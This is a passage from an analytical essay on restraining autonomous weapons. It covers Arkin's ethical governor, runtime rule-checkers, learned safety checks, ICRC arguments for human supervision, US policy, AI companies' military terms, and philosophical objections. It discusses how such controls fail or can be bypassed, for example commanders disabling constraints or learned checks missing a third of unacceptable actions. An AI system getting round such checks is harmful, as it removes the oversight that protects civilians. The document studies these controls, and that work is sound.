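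Their example is an AI therapist whose patient writes about going to the park to self-harm. A rule protecting the patient's location stops the system from alerting anyone. A human adviser then adds a higher-priority rule that the system should report a foreseeable risk of harm. Because the rules are explicit, the adviser can find and close the gap without retraining the system. But the gap became apparent only when the system failed to act, and in a weapon the first sign of a missing rule might be a death. GRACE has two proof-of-concept implementations, and a full version is in development.

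Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, replace the governor's yes-or-no decision with a graded correction. If u_base is the action that the machine proposes, their filter selects the action u that minimises

‖u − u_base‖² + ηΨ(u)

The first term measures how far u departs from the proposal. Ψ(u) is a weighted total of rule violations, and η sets how heavily that total counts. The filter also keeps a running total of violations to catch harm that builds up over a sequence of actions. In simulations of four machines crossing a shared space, the full method cut near-collisions from 18.7 to 2.4 per cent of time steps, while the share of completed tasks fell from 96.4 to 91.5 per cent.

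This is a sensible way to steer machines around one another but a poor model for a rule against killing civilians, because the formula weighs compliance against closeness to the originally proposed action. Unless η is large enough, the selected action can still break a rule. Arkin's governor does not weigh prohibitions this way, though its necessity table does something similar with collateral damage.

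Other designers use machine learning for the check itself. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) presents a governor that uses a small language model trained to judge written descriptions of actions. The governor converts the model's output into a risk score and moves a simulated robot arm to a safe position if the score reaches a threshold. On descriptions it had not seen in training, the model flagged 866 unacceptable actions and missed 419, about a third of the total. Such an error rate would be intolerable in a weapon. A learned check also loses much of the transparency that makes a separate governor attractive, because nobody can read its rules.

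Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that controls written solely by the organisation deploying an AI agent may limit what the agent can reach but do not settle the authority under which it acts. Their definition of an agent includes autonomous weapons. They propose registering each AI system to an identified legal person and checking its acts in real time against machine-readable legal instruments that reflect current legislation and court decisions. They list empirical validation among the open questions.

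### Why a separate check is attractive

The best argument for a governor is that it works however the action was produced. Engineers can constrain each behaviour only if they can write or examine its rules, which they cannot do for a neural network that learned to fly and aim by trial and error. A governor needs only the output, in a form it can evaluate, such as a proposal to release a particular bomb at a particular place. It therefore has a clear advantage over ethical behavioural control as militaries adopt more machine learning. A military could also replace the control system without rewriting the constraints.

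Separation also makes the restraint easier to inspect. Lawyers can compare the plain-language description of each constraint with its formula, and engineers can test or verify one component instead of dozens of behaviours. If the governor suppresses an attack, it can identify the constraint responsible. Investigators can then tell whether an error lay in the rule or in the information about the target, which is much harder when restraint is spread throughout a control system. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that he also wanted messages to go to military lawyers for after-action review, which he hoped would discourage soldiers from making illegal attacks.

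Arkin and colleagues planned a partial remedy for misidentifications that affect both the behaviours and the governor. Before allowing an attack, the governor would reassess the target using the Global Information Grid, the US military's information network. A report from another aircraft could then reveal an error in the robot's own camera. But they had not yet decided how to combine such evidence, and the two simulated missions did not test whether the governor could correct a mistaken identification.

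### The bottleneck objection

The governor has been described as a bottleneck, and the independent researcher Musandu (2014) takes that description literally. He argues that armed forces compete to observe, decide and act faster than the enemy, so a bottleneck is highly undesirable on an autonomous weapon. He adds that the real world contains more situations than programmers can anticipate, so the governor might become a "functionality choke" that blocks many legitimate attacks and makes the weapon useless to the military.

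His complaint about speed is easier to answer. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) built a check that applies nine rules to a care robot, most of them with exceptions. One rule requires the robot to show a patient the next exercise, unless the patient has physical problems, in which case it must suspend the session and alert a nurse. In 750 tests with simulated conditions, the check always produced the response that the rules required. It added a delay of 76 milliseconds on average and never more than 104, even though the robot communicated with it over a wireless network. Evaluating the rules accounted for less than 2 milliseconds of the delay on average.

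A delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters to an aircraft deciding whether to bomb a convoy. The delay could matter more with a larger rulebook, because De Sanctis and colleagues found that evaluation time rose with roughly the square of the number of clauses. Searching through weapons and release positions, or simulating consequences as Winfield's engine does, also takes more computation than evaluating a few rules. Arkin and colleagues published no timings for their governor.

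The complaint about blocked attacks is stronger, because the governor suppresses any attack that no obligation covers, including lawful ones that nobody foresaw. This is acceptable on a mission like the simulated convoy hunt, where the aircraft loses an opportunity, the planning layer can try something else, and nobody dies because it held fire. But if the robot is protecting people who are already under attack, they can die because a shot was wrongly blocked. Musandu's own design also forbids attacks that break the laws of war or the rules of engagement, but it verifies compliance before the weapon initiates an attack, which brings it closer to ethical behavioural control.

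A governor that blocks too much may also lose its users' support. Each constraint in Arkin's design can be marked active or inactive, partly to allow for operator overrides. Commanders will be tempted to switch off a rule that keeps stopping attacks they consider lawful, and that rule will then no longer stop unlawful attacks either.

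## The case for human judgement and supervision

In Arkin's design, software permits or blocks each attack. Supporters of human supervision argue that people must judge the attacks too. The ICRC has made the most detailed case for this. On 24 November 2026 its president, Mirjana Spoljaric (2026), told the UN Security Council that no new weapon or way of fighting should put hostilities beyond human control.

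### Why the ICRC wants people to judge attacks

The argument starts from the ICRC's view that the legal duties fall on people, however sophisticated the weapon. Additional Protocol I of 1977, the main treaty on the conduct of hostilities, assigns several of these duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". On this view, Arkin's governor is a feature of a weapon, like a fuse or a self-deactivation timer. The ICRC accepts that such features matter when a commander chooses between weapons, but it does not accept that they fulfil the commander's duty to take all feasible precautions.

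Lawyers disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. If it begins when the sensors find a target, nobody may be making a decision when the law requires one. The ICRC therefore says the attack begins at activation, the last point at which a person has to act. It compares this with a 1996 protocol on mines, under which several rules that normally govern attacks take effect when soldiers lay a mine, not when somebody steps on it.

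The ICRC also argues that the legal status of a target depends on context that a target profile cannot capture. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base keeps his protection from attack if he means to sell them for his own profit, but soldiers may attack him while he is taking them to the enemy, because he is then directly participating in hostilities. A soldier who lays down a rifle to surrender may move much like one who is about to raise it and fire. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since Belgium and France treat it as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to negotiate.

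Some objects take more context than others to identify as military objectives. A tank or a warship is a military objective "by nature", and its status rarely changes between the weapon's activation and its strike. A hotel is a military objective only in some circumstances, for example while troops are staying in it. A weapon set to target utility trucks that soldiers have borrowed may also strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. The ICRC would therefore limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, a narrower range of targets than the law permits.

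These examples are less decisive than they look, because a human supervisor may lack the same information the weapon does. An operator who watches the theft through the weapon's camera cannot see the thief's motive either. People have an advantage when they can telephone a nearby patrol, draw on what they know of the area, or wait. The argument from context therefore supports supervision by someone with time and independent information, but gives little support for supervision by an operator with a few seconds and a single video feed. The ICRC also states that only humans can reliably assess such context, but it offers no measurements. Arkin hypothesises roughly the opposite, and he has no combat data either.

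The legal argument does not depend on whether people or machines perform better, but it leaves open how much of the work a commander can delegate before human judgement of an attack's lawfulness becomes meaningless. A commander may rely on a guided missile to reach its target without steering it. Arkin could reply that a commander may likewise rely on a governor that engineers have shown to be dependable, but the ICRC holds that a person must also judge whether the machine's processes are good enough for the attack to be lawful.

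The ICRC's most practical argument is based on the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. This duty continues while the attack is under way, so instructions issued beforehand are not sufficient precautions on their own. The ICRC therefore wants designers to let users monitor a weapon, intervene in time and switch it off. It adds that attackers cannot use a weapon's speed as an excuse. The law may require them to use a slower weapon if that would let somebody intervene and so reduce civilian harm. This answers Arkin's point about machine speed well when the target is a parked lorry, but much less well when a missile is seconds away from a ship and no slower defence would work.

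### Approval, vetoes and limits set in advance

A person can supervise a weapon by approving each attack, by vetoing attacks that the weapon has begun, or by setting its targets, area and duration before activation.

Requiring an operator to approve each attack and giving the operator only a veto have opposite results when the operator does nothing. Suppose a system selects 200 targets, ten of which are civilians it has misidentified, and the operator is distracted during a random 20 of these cases. None of those 20 attacks goes ahead if each needs approval, but all of them go ahead if the operator has only a veto, and on average one of them is an attack on a civilian. The same difference arises when an enemy jams the communications link, unless the designers have made the weapon hold fire without a signal. The military disadvantage of requiring approval is that, in this example, it also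 stops about 19 lawful attacks.

Limits set in advance need no link and no attention during the attack. They work by reducing what the weapon can encounter. Suppose that a weapon would mistake certain civilian lorries for military ones, and that these lorries appear independently and at random at a rate r, per square kilometre per hour. If the weapon searches an area A for a time T, the chance that it meets at least one is

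P = 1 − e^(−rAT)

With r = 0.01, a weapon that searches 5 square kilometres for one hour has about a 5 per cent chance of meeting such a lorry. One that searches 50 square kilometres for ten hours has a chance above 99 per cent. To make the second weapon as safe as the first, its commander would need far better recognition software or a supervisor who catches nearly every error.

The ICRC asks for limits set in advance and a human veto, but not for a person to approve every attack. It would limit the types of target, the duration and area of the operation, and the number of attacks, and would allow use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Where supervision is not feasible, it would require the weapon to destroy or neutralise itself. The 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines set a similar design requirement for weapons without a supervisor, allowing unanchored contact mines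 only if they became harmless within an hour of the layer losing control of them.

### Meaningful human control

An operator who presses a button whenever a green light appears approves every attack without judging any of them. The British campaign group Article 36, which brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, holds that this is not enough. Many governments and campaigners adopted the phrase without agreeing on what makes control meaningful.

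In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for such control, which they adapted from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Fischer and Ravizza tie moral responsibility to a person's own capacity to recognise reasons and act on them.

- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. If an ambulance arrives and this gives the commander a reason to hold fire, the weapon holds fire.
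- **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. That person must understand what the system can do, and must recognise that others could justifiably hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires a stop button. The operator with the green light is in the loop, yet the arrangement may fail both conditions, because the operator's reasons make no difference to what the weapon attacks and the operator does not understand the system well enough for tracing. A weapon could also meet both conditions with nobody watching it, if its behaviour matched its users' reasons closely enough and one of them understood it.

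Built-in restraint can therefore meet part of the tracking condition. A weapon programmed to hold fire when a soldier raises both hands responds to a reason that its designers and commanders share. Arkin's governor responds to similar reasons when it blocks an attack near a cultural landmark. In both cases engineers put human reasons into the software beforehand, so Arkin's proposals overlap with meaningful human control more than a choice between software and supervisors suggests.

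Unlike encoded prohibitions, supervision and time limits can stop a weapon when people acquire new reasons to stop after activating it. Suppose that a commander activates a weapon at ten o'clock and the two sides agree to a ceasefire at eleven. Every tank in the area still matches the target profile, and none of the weapon's encoded prohibitions applies. The commander now has a decisive reason to stop, but the weapon will stop only if somebody can send it a command or its operating time has run out.

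Arkin's design also partly provides for tracing, because the governor permits no attack until somebody has accepted responsibility. But a person can accept responsibility without understanding the system. An officer might read a description of every constraint and still not realise that the system would not protect a cemetery missing from the map. Whether a court could convict that officer is a separate question.

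Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, takes the purpose of the standard to be avoiding responsibility gaps, and finds an ambiguity in how others have applied it. The reasons a system tracks could be those that actually motivate people or those that ought to. If a commander wants revenge on a village, a weapon that tracks his motives will attack it, while one that tracks the reasons that ought to motivate him will not. A perfectly obedient weapon meets the tracking condition on the first reading and can still be used for a massacre. On the second reading, the designers have to decide which reasons are good, and they will probably need something like Arkin's prohibitions to implement that decision.

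In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the ICRC advised that the principle of human control should guide a treaty even if the text does not state it as a requirement. This is sensible because an inspector can check whether a weapon shuts down after an hour much more easily than whether its operator's control was meaningful.

### The Pentagon's directive

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, or even to watch the weapon. American diplomats told the Geneva expert group in 2018 that no single level of judgement is appropriate in every context. A commander who chooses the target type, area and time beforehand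 may therefore have exercised enough judgement.

Much of the directive concerns design. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Developers must test it under realistic conditions, and most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Certain supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks are exempt from this review, but the directive does not require supervision for autonomous weapons in general.

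The word "appropriate" lets one policy cover a ship's missile defences and a long-range drone. It also makes the policy hard to break, because the officials who apply it decide what is appropriate. The directive is a departmental policy, so it is easier to change than a statute or a treaty. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the directive's definitions rather than replacing them, as the Pentagon pushes to integrate AI into weapons.

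The Pentagon is also reorganising itself for wider use of autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo gave officials deadlines for developing the command, two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed it.

### AI companies' terms

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, was over whether a supplier could impose a stricter rule than the government's own. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to permit their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

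Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI models were not reliable enough to power them. A sufficiently reliable model would remove his objection but not the ICRC's, which rests partly on the claim that people should make legal judgements however well the machine performs.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon during the dispute. The contract language it published bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or departmental policy requires human control. Since Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, this clause leaves most of the decision about human control to the Pentagon. OpenAI also said that it would provide its models only through the cloud and not install them on devices in the field.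 This design limit makes the models harder to use aboard a weapon that has to work without a link, but it does not prevent a model in a data centre from choosing targets for weapons elsewhere.

### The treaty talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed a treaty mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement whose protocols restrict particular weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the ICRC supports a "two-tier" treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest.

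The ICRC proposes two prohibitions, which would limit both design and use. One would cover weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and the other would cover weapons that target people. The ICRC considers many weapons of the first kind illegal already, because using them amounts to firing blind. It is especially concerned about machine learning that changes how a weapon functions after activation, and Arkin excluded opaque learning from his ethical components for a similar reason. The second tier of the proposal combines limits on targets, area, duration and scale with requirements for human supervision, so the ICRC's proposed treaty would require both design limits and supervision.

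Before the experts' last session, in August 2026, the ICRC (2026) called their draft a sufficient basis for negotiations but recommended adding the ban on targeting people and the restriction to objects that are military by nature. These two provisions would most reduce the need to judge context, because they would keep autonomous weapons away from the targets whose status changes fastest.

The review conference in November did not open negotiations, and states now have until 2028 to work out a possible accord, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations immediately. The CCW has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant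 achievement", while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so a few opponents cannot stop it. In 2023, as the ICRC reported, 164 states supported a resolution from Austria and 43 co-sponsors on the urgent need to address autonomous weapons. Such resolutions do not bind states, and this one did not require supervision or any particular design feature in a weapon. Supporters could still use the Assembly to start treaty negotiations without Russia or the United States. States took a comparable route when they negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines outside the CCW. That ban greatly reduced the number of victims, although several major military powers never joined it.

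The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people before these weapons spread, as states did with blinding lasers in 1995. In August 2026 Al-Monitor reported that experts knew of no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons directly against people. Three months later, activists told the Associated Press that armed drones able to strike independently had already appeared in a few conflict zones. Both reports may be true, because a person may still approve each attack by a drone that can strike without approval. An observer on the ground usually cannot tell whether anyone did.

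## The case that a machine's conduct cannot be ethical

Part of the ICRC's case for human judgement would weaken if machines became better than people at recognising surrender or estimating civilian harm. But the ICRC separates worries about the limits of technology from ethical objections that hold whatever the technology can do. *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018) starts from the same division. Most objections of the second kind begin with the claim that even a machine that attacks only lawful targets does not understand why attacking anyone else would be wrong.

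The claim that a machine's conduct cannot be ethical could be about the conduct's moral worth, its permissibility, or both. An action has moral worth if the agent deserves credit for it, given the agent's reasons for acting. An action is permissible if it is not wrong. A surgeon who operates only for the fee deserves little moral credit, but the operation is permissible and the patient benefits.

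### Right actions and right reasons

In 1785, the German philosopher Immanuel Kant distinguished between acting in accordance with duty and acting from duty, using the example of a shopkeeper who charges every customer the same fair price. If the shopkeeper does this because a reputation for honesty attracts business, he acts only in accordance with duty. Kant held that only action from duty has moral worth. He did not mean that the self-interested shopkeeper had done wrong, and the customers pay a fair price whatever his motive.

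Aristotle was more interested in character. He thought people acquire virtues by habit, becoming brave by doing brave things as builders learn by building. But he noted that somebody can write a grammatical sentence by luck, or by following another person's instructions, without knowing grammar. To act justly in the full sense, people must know what they are doing, choose the just act for its own sake and act from a settled character. They also need practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and what to do about it.

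Ethical behavioural control draws on military drill, so it gives a robot something like Aristotle's habits, but not practical wisdom or any concern for justice. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, give the example of a little boy who refrains from hitting his brother only because he fears the consequences. He may deserve praise for obedience, but he has not shown moral maturity. A robot that holds fire when a soldier raises both hands understands less than the boy, who knows how a punch feels. On Kant's account and on Aristotle's, the robot's restraint has no moral worth, even though it spares the soldier's life.

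### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

In 2006 the philosopher James Moor sorted machines and people into four categories, which Winfield (2025) describes as ranging from no moral agency to full agency. Ethical-impact agents are machines whose use has good or bad consequences. Implicit ethical agents are machines built to avoid doing wrong, such as a cash machine that pays out the correct amount. Explicit ethical agents represent ethical considerations in some form and reason from them to an action. Full ethical agents, such as ordinary adults, also have consciousness, intentions and free will.

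Ethical behavioural control would make a robot an implicit ethical agent, because the rule against firing at a person with raised hands would be part of how the firing behaviour works, like the cash machine's counting mechanism. Arkin's governor reasons from stored prohibitions and obligations, so it is an explicit ethical agent, though a very narrow one.

Implicit and explicit ethical agents differ less than their names suggest. If engineers worked out the governor's output for every possible situation and wrote the results into the robot's behaviours, the robot would fire on the same occasions as before, but it would be an implicit agent instead of an explicit one. It could no longer report which prohibition had stopped an attack, and commanders would find it harder to add a rule. It would not lose any understanding, because the governor never had any and only treated statements such as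 "near a cultural landmark" as true or false. Nothing in the software connects that phrase with worship or mourning.

### The right-reasons argument

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser looked for an objection to autonomous weapons that better engineering could not remove. One of their arguments depends on whether anyone can write moral judgement down as rules. The other grants that a machine might one day make moral decisions as well as a person does, and runs as follows:

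1. Those who kill in war should do so for the right reasons, for example because the target is an enemy combatant whose death serves a just cause.
2. Acting for a reason requires mental states. On one view the agent needs beliefs and desires, and on another the agent must regard some fact as counting in favour of the action.
3. Machines lack these states, which probably require consciousness.
4. A machine therefore cannot kill for the right reasons, and this counts against letting it decide whom to kill.

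The third step may not hold forever. In *Should we stop killer robots* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015), the philosopher John Danaher warns that claims about what artificial intelligence can never do tend to turn out false. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that useful military robots will at least have to interpret human blame and respond to it, because they will sometimes make mistakes. Arkin's ethical adaptor already does this crudely when an operator's criticism raises its guilt value. But the argument is about whether a machine can see why blame is deserved, not just respond to it.

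The first step is more controversial. Skerker and colleagues recount that Christian writers on just war have cared about the soldier's state of mind since Augustine. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser support the requirement with two imaginary soldiers. A racist joins a just war because it lets him kill members of an ethnic group he hates, but he kills only lawful targets. A sociopath also follows the rules, although moral considerations don't move him. Many people would object to an army that deliberately recruited such men, and on this argument an army of autonomous weapons is like an army of sociopaths.

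People who might be killed by mistake have reason to care more about accuracy than about motives. Danaher compares a soldier with sound moral judgement, who selects a wrong target 20 per cent of the time, with a machine that has no moral judgement but selects a wrong target only 5 per cent of the time. Over 100 attacks, choosing the soldier would mean 15 more wrongful ones, whose victims would die so that the attacker could be someone with better reasons. These percentages are invented, so they show only what would follow if machines became more accurate. But Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that machines might make fewer mistakes about the facts and in carrying out decisions.

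The comparison with soldiers weakens the argument in another way. Skerker and colleagues, two of whom devised the argument, concede that it "cuts both ways", since a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill*, concludes that such a machine is preferable to regular troops, who will probably act for the right reasons but may not. This goes a little too far, because a machine that acts for no reasons is arguably better than a racist soldier but not obviously better than one who usually acts for good reasons. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also rejects the argument as unsound.

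Purves, Jenkins and Strawser claim to have found a serious reason against using autonomous weapons, though one that other reasons can outweigh. Their discussion of landmines shows how limited that reason is. An ordinary mine kills whoever steps on it, while a more advanced mine that could tell soldiers from children would choose its victims. Because it would not choose for the right reasons, the objection applies to it and not to the ordinary mine. They accept this, but add that the advanced mine would be morally better in that it would spare civilians. An objection that applies to a mine only once it can spare children should not count for much in deciding which weapon to use. The argument gives good grounds for denying moral worth to a machine's lawful killings, but it does little to show that they are impermissible.

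Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, argues that causing fewer wrongful deaths is not enough to make a weapon permissible. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself by saying that other soldiers typically kill three. In Sparrow's view, autonomous weapons would not become permissible even if civilians preferred them. If an army offers villagers a choice between these weapons and badly trained, heavily armed 19-year-olds, it has coerced any consent they give.

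Sparrow is right that a lesser threat is still a threat, and the army still has to justify fighting in the village at all. But if the attack is justified, the villagers' preference is good evidence about which option treats them less badly. It is also hard to call a commander negligent for choosing the weapon expected to kill the fewest civilians. Arkin's defense of autonomous weapons relies largely on the number of lives saved, but *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015) defends their use in some circumstances by appealing to the just war tradition.

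### Matthias's critique of the governor

Andreas Matthias, a philosopher who spent over a decade as a software developer, objects to the idea of an ethical governor rather than to a particular fault in Arkin's prototype. In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), he calls its comparison to a steam engine's governor "dangerously misleading".

One reason is that an army has a conflict of interest in restraining its own robots. The owner of a steam engine wants its governor to work because an engine that runs too fast may break, but an army wants to win and so may prefer a governor that lets its robots fire. Matthias told Reisener and Lehr (2012), in *Andreas Matthias im Gespräch*, that impartial moral rules would sometimes favour the enemy, which no army would accept. The code is also secret, so neither the public nor the enemy can check what it does.

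The conflict of interest is real, but the same army also trains, commands and promotes the human supervisors who might replace the governor. Matthias suggests independent designers, public code and democratic approval as remedies. He doubts that any army will adopt them, but concedes that if enough such conditions were met, a machine might act better in war than a person. This part of his critique therefore concerns who builds and controls a governor, and leaves open whether a governor could make attacks permissible under better institutions.

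Matthias also objects that a mechanical governor corrects deviations from a set speed, while morality sometimes requires people to question the standard itself. He points to Germans who saved lives by refusing orders under the Nazis, and to soldiers who refused to fire on their fellow citizens during the Arab Spring, when robots programmed to obey would have fired. Arkin could answer that his governor blocks any attack that violates a prohibition, and that nobody can frighten it into compliance. But although the "two-key" permission protects the prohibitions from a rogue officer, a government that orders a massacre can rewrite them because it holds both keys.

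Matthias's best argument is that replacing soldiers with robots removes people who might refuse orders, which could lead to more deaths even if every robot followed its rules perfectly. This argument does not depend on whether a robot's conduct has moral worth. The number of additional deaths would depend on how often soldiers refuse, and Matthias gives examples of refusal but does not estimate how common it is.

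Matthias also accuses Arkin of confusing law, military orders and morality. He cites rules of engagement that Arkin reproduced from the Kosovo conflict. One rule protects civilians and civilian objects, while another makes an enemy aircraft flying over enemy territory a legitimate target. Matthias reads the second rule as covering airliners, which would make it contradict the first. Arkin's governor gives prohibitions priority, so it would block an attack on an airliner if the robot recognised it as one.

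A person can follow the law and still act immorally, as Schieman observes in the journal *Existenz*. A robot that kills an enemy soldier a minute before an agreed ceasefire may break no rule, even though the death achieves nothing. "Legal governor" would therefore be a more accurate name for Arkin's "ethical governor". The component would be just as useful under that name, and commanders might be less likely to treat its approval as a moral verdict.

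Sparrow calls ethics "a realm of meanings" and argues that no set of rules for separating murder from other killing captures why murder is a great evil. People grasp this through a network of moral and emotional responses, such as grief and guilt. On this view, a machine that is not a full moral agent could be called ethical only if ethics were nothing more than outward behaviour.

That may well be right about ethics, but a governor's practical task is to classify the attacks it encounters. Sparrow accepts that robots might do this more reliably than people in restricted settings, such as attacks on warships, tanks or aircraft within a defined area. A robot that does not understand what murder means could therefore still commit fewer unlawful killings than the crew it replaced.

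### Howard's defence of virtuous machines

Don Howard, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, accepts that nobody can write a rule for every situation in war. In an article for the Dakota Digital Academy, *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, he proposes adding machine learning to Arkin's rules, so that robots develop habits of moral response much as children do. His proposal is closer to Aristotle than ethical behavioural control is, because the machine would acquire its habits through experience instead of receiving fixed responses from an engineer.

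Arkin rejects such learning because operators could not reliably predict the robot's behaviour and the robot could not justify its choices. Howard replies that people are also somewhat unpredictable and often make up their justifications afterwards. He asks why anyone should demand more of robots. One answer is that an army can copy a network with a bad habit into thousands of weapons, while a soldier with the same habit affects the people that soldier meets.

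Howard's main claim requires only that robots behave better than the average human soldier, not that they be virtuous in Aristotle's full sense. His example is the American air attack in October 2015 on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. He argues that a drone of Arkin's design, carrying a list of protected coordinates, would not have fired on the hospital unless a person overrode it. That is plausible if the list was accurate and the drone correctly identified its target. But engineers could install the same check on an aircraft with a human crew, so the example supports Arkin's governor much more than it supports autonomy.

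Howard wants states to strengthen the legal reviews required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, rather than adopt a ban. In these reviews, states must determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. His longer journal article, *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Weapons* (Howard, 2022), makes the same recommendation. Experts would specify what each kind of weapon must be able to distinguish, and developers would have to show in realistic tests that the weapon can do so. An anti-tank missile might only need to tell tanks from passenger vehicles, while a robot guarding a checkpoint would need to make far finer distinctions.

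Such tests measure conduct, not motives, which suits a decision about permissibility. However, Howard would let each state certify its own weapons, so the conflict of interest that Matthias describes would affect the tests as well as the governor. Howard acknowledges that existing reviews are sometimes perfunctory and that few states have confirmed that they conduct them regularly.

### The dignity of the person killed

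The right-reasons argument concerns a fault in the killer, whereas under the dignity argument the victim is wronged, even if the victim is a combatant whom a human soldier could lawfully have killed. The dignity argument, if it succeeds, therefore bears directly on whether the killing is permissible. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that humans must not delegate the decision to kill, because a machine cannot recognise the humanity of its target. Human Rights Watch, a leading campaigner for a ban, adds that machines cannot comprehend the value of a life. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems a threat to human dignity* (2018) quotes Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn as saying that programming a machine to "decide" to kill a human means abandoning the concept of human dignity.

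Sparrow's version draws on a 1972 essay by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued that people must treat even their enemies as persons. A soldier who shoots a combatant for fighting responds to something about that person. Sparrow argues that this relationship is missing when a machine chooses the target, because in a sense nobody decides that the person should die.

Sparrow himself then raises the best objection, which is that if respect is possible with a cruise missile or a mine, it should be possible for an officer who launches an autonomous weapon. An officer who launches a cruise missile at a target 1,000 kilometres away rarely knows who will die, and a mine kills whoever triggers it. Ordinary war already includes a great deal of killing without much thought for the individual. Howard adds that a drone operator often watches a target for hours and knows far more about the person than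 an artillery officer does.

Sparrow's argument is strongest if the robot itself does the killing, rather than serving as the officer's tool. But Skerker and colleagues point out that a robot that was a full moral agent could respect its victims. The argument therefore needs a machine with enough agency to come between the officer and the victim, but too little to be a moral agent. Sparrow admits that some planned autonomous weapons probably have no agency.

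Sparrow's second argument avoids this problem. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes no suffering, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt, and what counts as contempt depends partly on shared social attitudes. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to killing by robots, and concludes that sending a robot to kill people treats them "like vermin". His argument therefore makes the wrong depend on public opinion, which could change if autonomous weapons became familiar or proved to save lives. He concedes that this makes the case weaker than critics of autonomous weapons might like, but thinks it is strong enough to justify a treaty.

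Skerker and colleagues offer a different explanation of why many people find such killing grotesque. On their account, soldiers give up their right not to be attacked, but only to enemy soldiers who can understand the value of life and who accept the same risk in return. An enemy soldier cannot transfer this permission to a machine, just as an accountant with permission to see a client's finances may not send them to another firm. A rifle does not raise this problem, because the soldier who fires it chooses the target.

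MacIntosh (2017) takes nearly the opposite view, that deploying a robot is ethically much like deploying a soldier, because in both cases a commander relies on an agent without directly controlling it. The permission theory also awkwardly implies that mines violate the agreement, since they meet the ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons. And soldiers might not insist on human attackers if they could choose the terms. Many might prefer a machine that reliably recognised surrender to a frightened conscript who did not.

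Other writers doubt that dignity alone can support a ban. Amanda Sharkey (2018) agrees that autonomous weapons can violate dignity in several ways, but notes that other weapons and technologies do too, and advises opponents to use several kinds of argument. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* adds that opponents have not agreed on a feature that is common to all autonomous weapons, unique to them, and always a violation of dignity.

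The dignity argument also fits poorly with the ICRC's proposal to ban autonomous attacks on people but not on tanks and warships. A tank's crew have as much dignity as soldiers on foot, and a machine that destroys the tank may kill the whole crew. To justify treating the two cases differently, the ICRC has to rely on its practical point that tanks are easier to identify as military targets.

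## Whether permissible parts make a permissible whole

Even if a machine can act permissibly without understanding why, engineers still have to make its conduct permissible as a whole. Arkin concedes in his 2007 report that designing every behaviour to be ethical does not guarantee that the robot's combined action will be ethical. This can happen even if every sensor is accurate and every behaviour follows its rules.

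### Selecting and blending responses

At a single moment, the guarantee holds if the coordination function picks one behaviour's response and discards the rest. Let r_1, …, r_n be the responses of the active behaviours. By design, none of them is in P_l-unethical, the set of forbidden lethal responses. The overt response ρ is one of them, so it is not in that set either.

Blending breaks the guarantee. Suppose that two behaviours each recommend a direction in which to fire, one at a bearing of 60 degrees and the other at 120 degrees, and that both shots are permissible. With equal weights, the robot fires at

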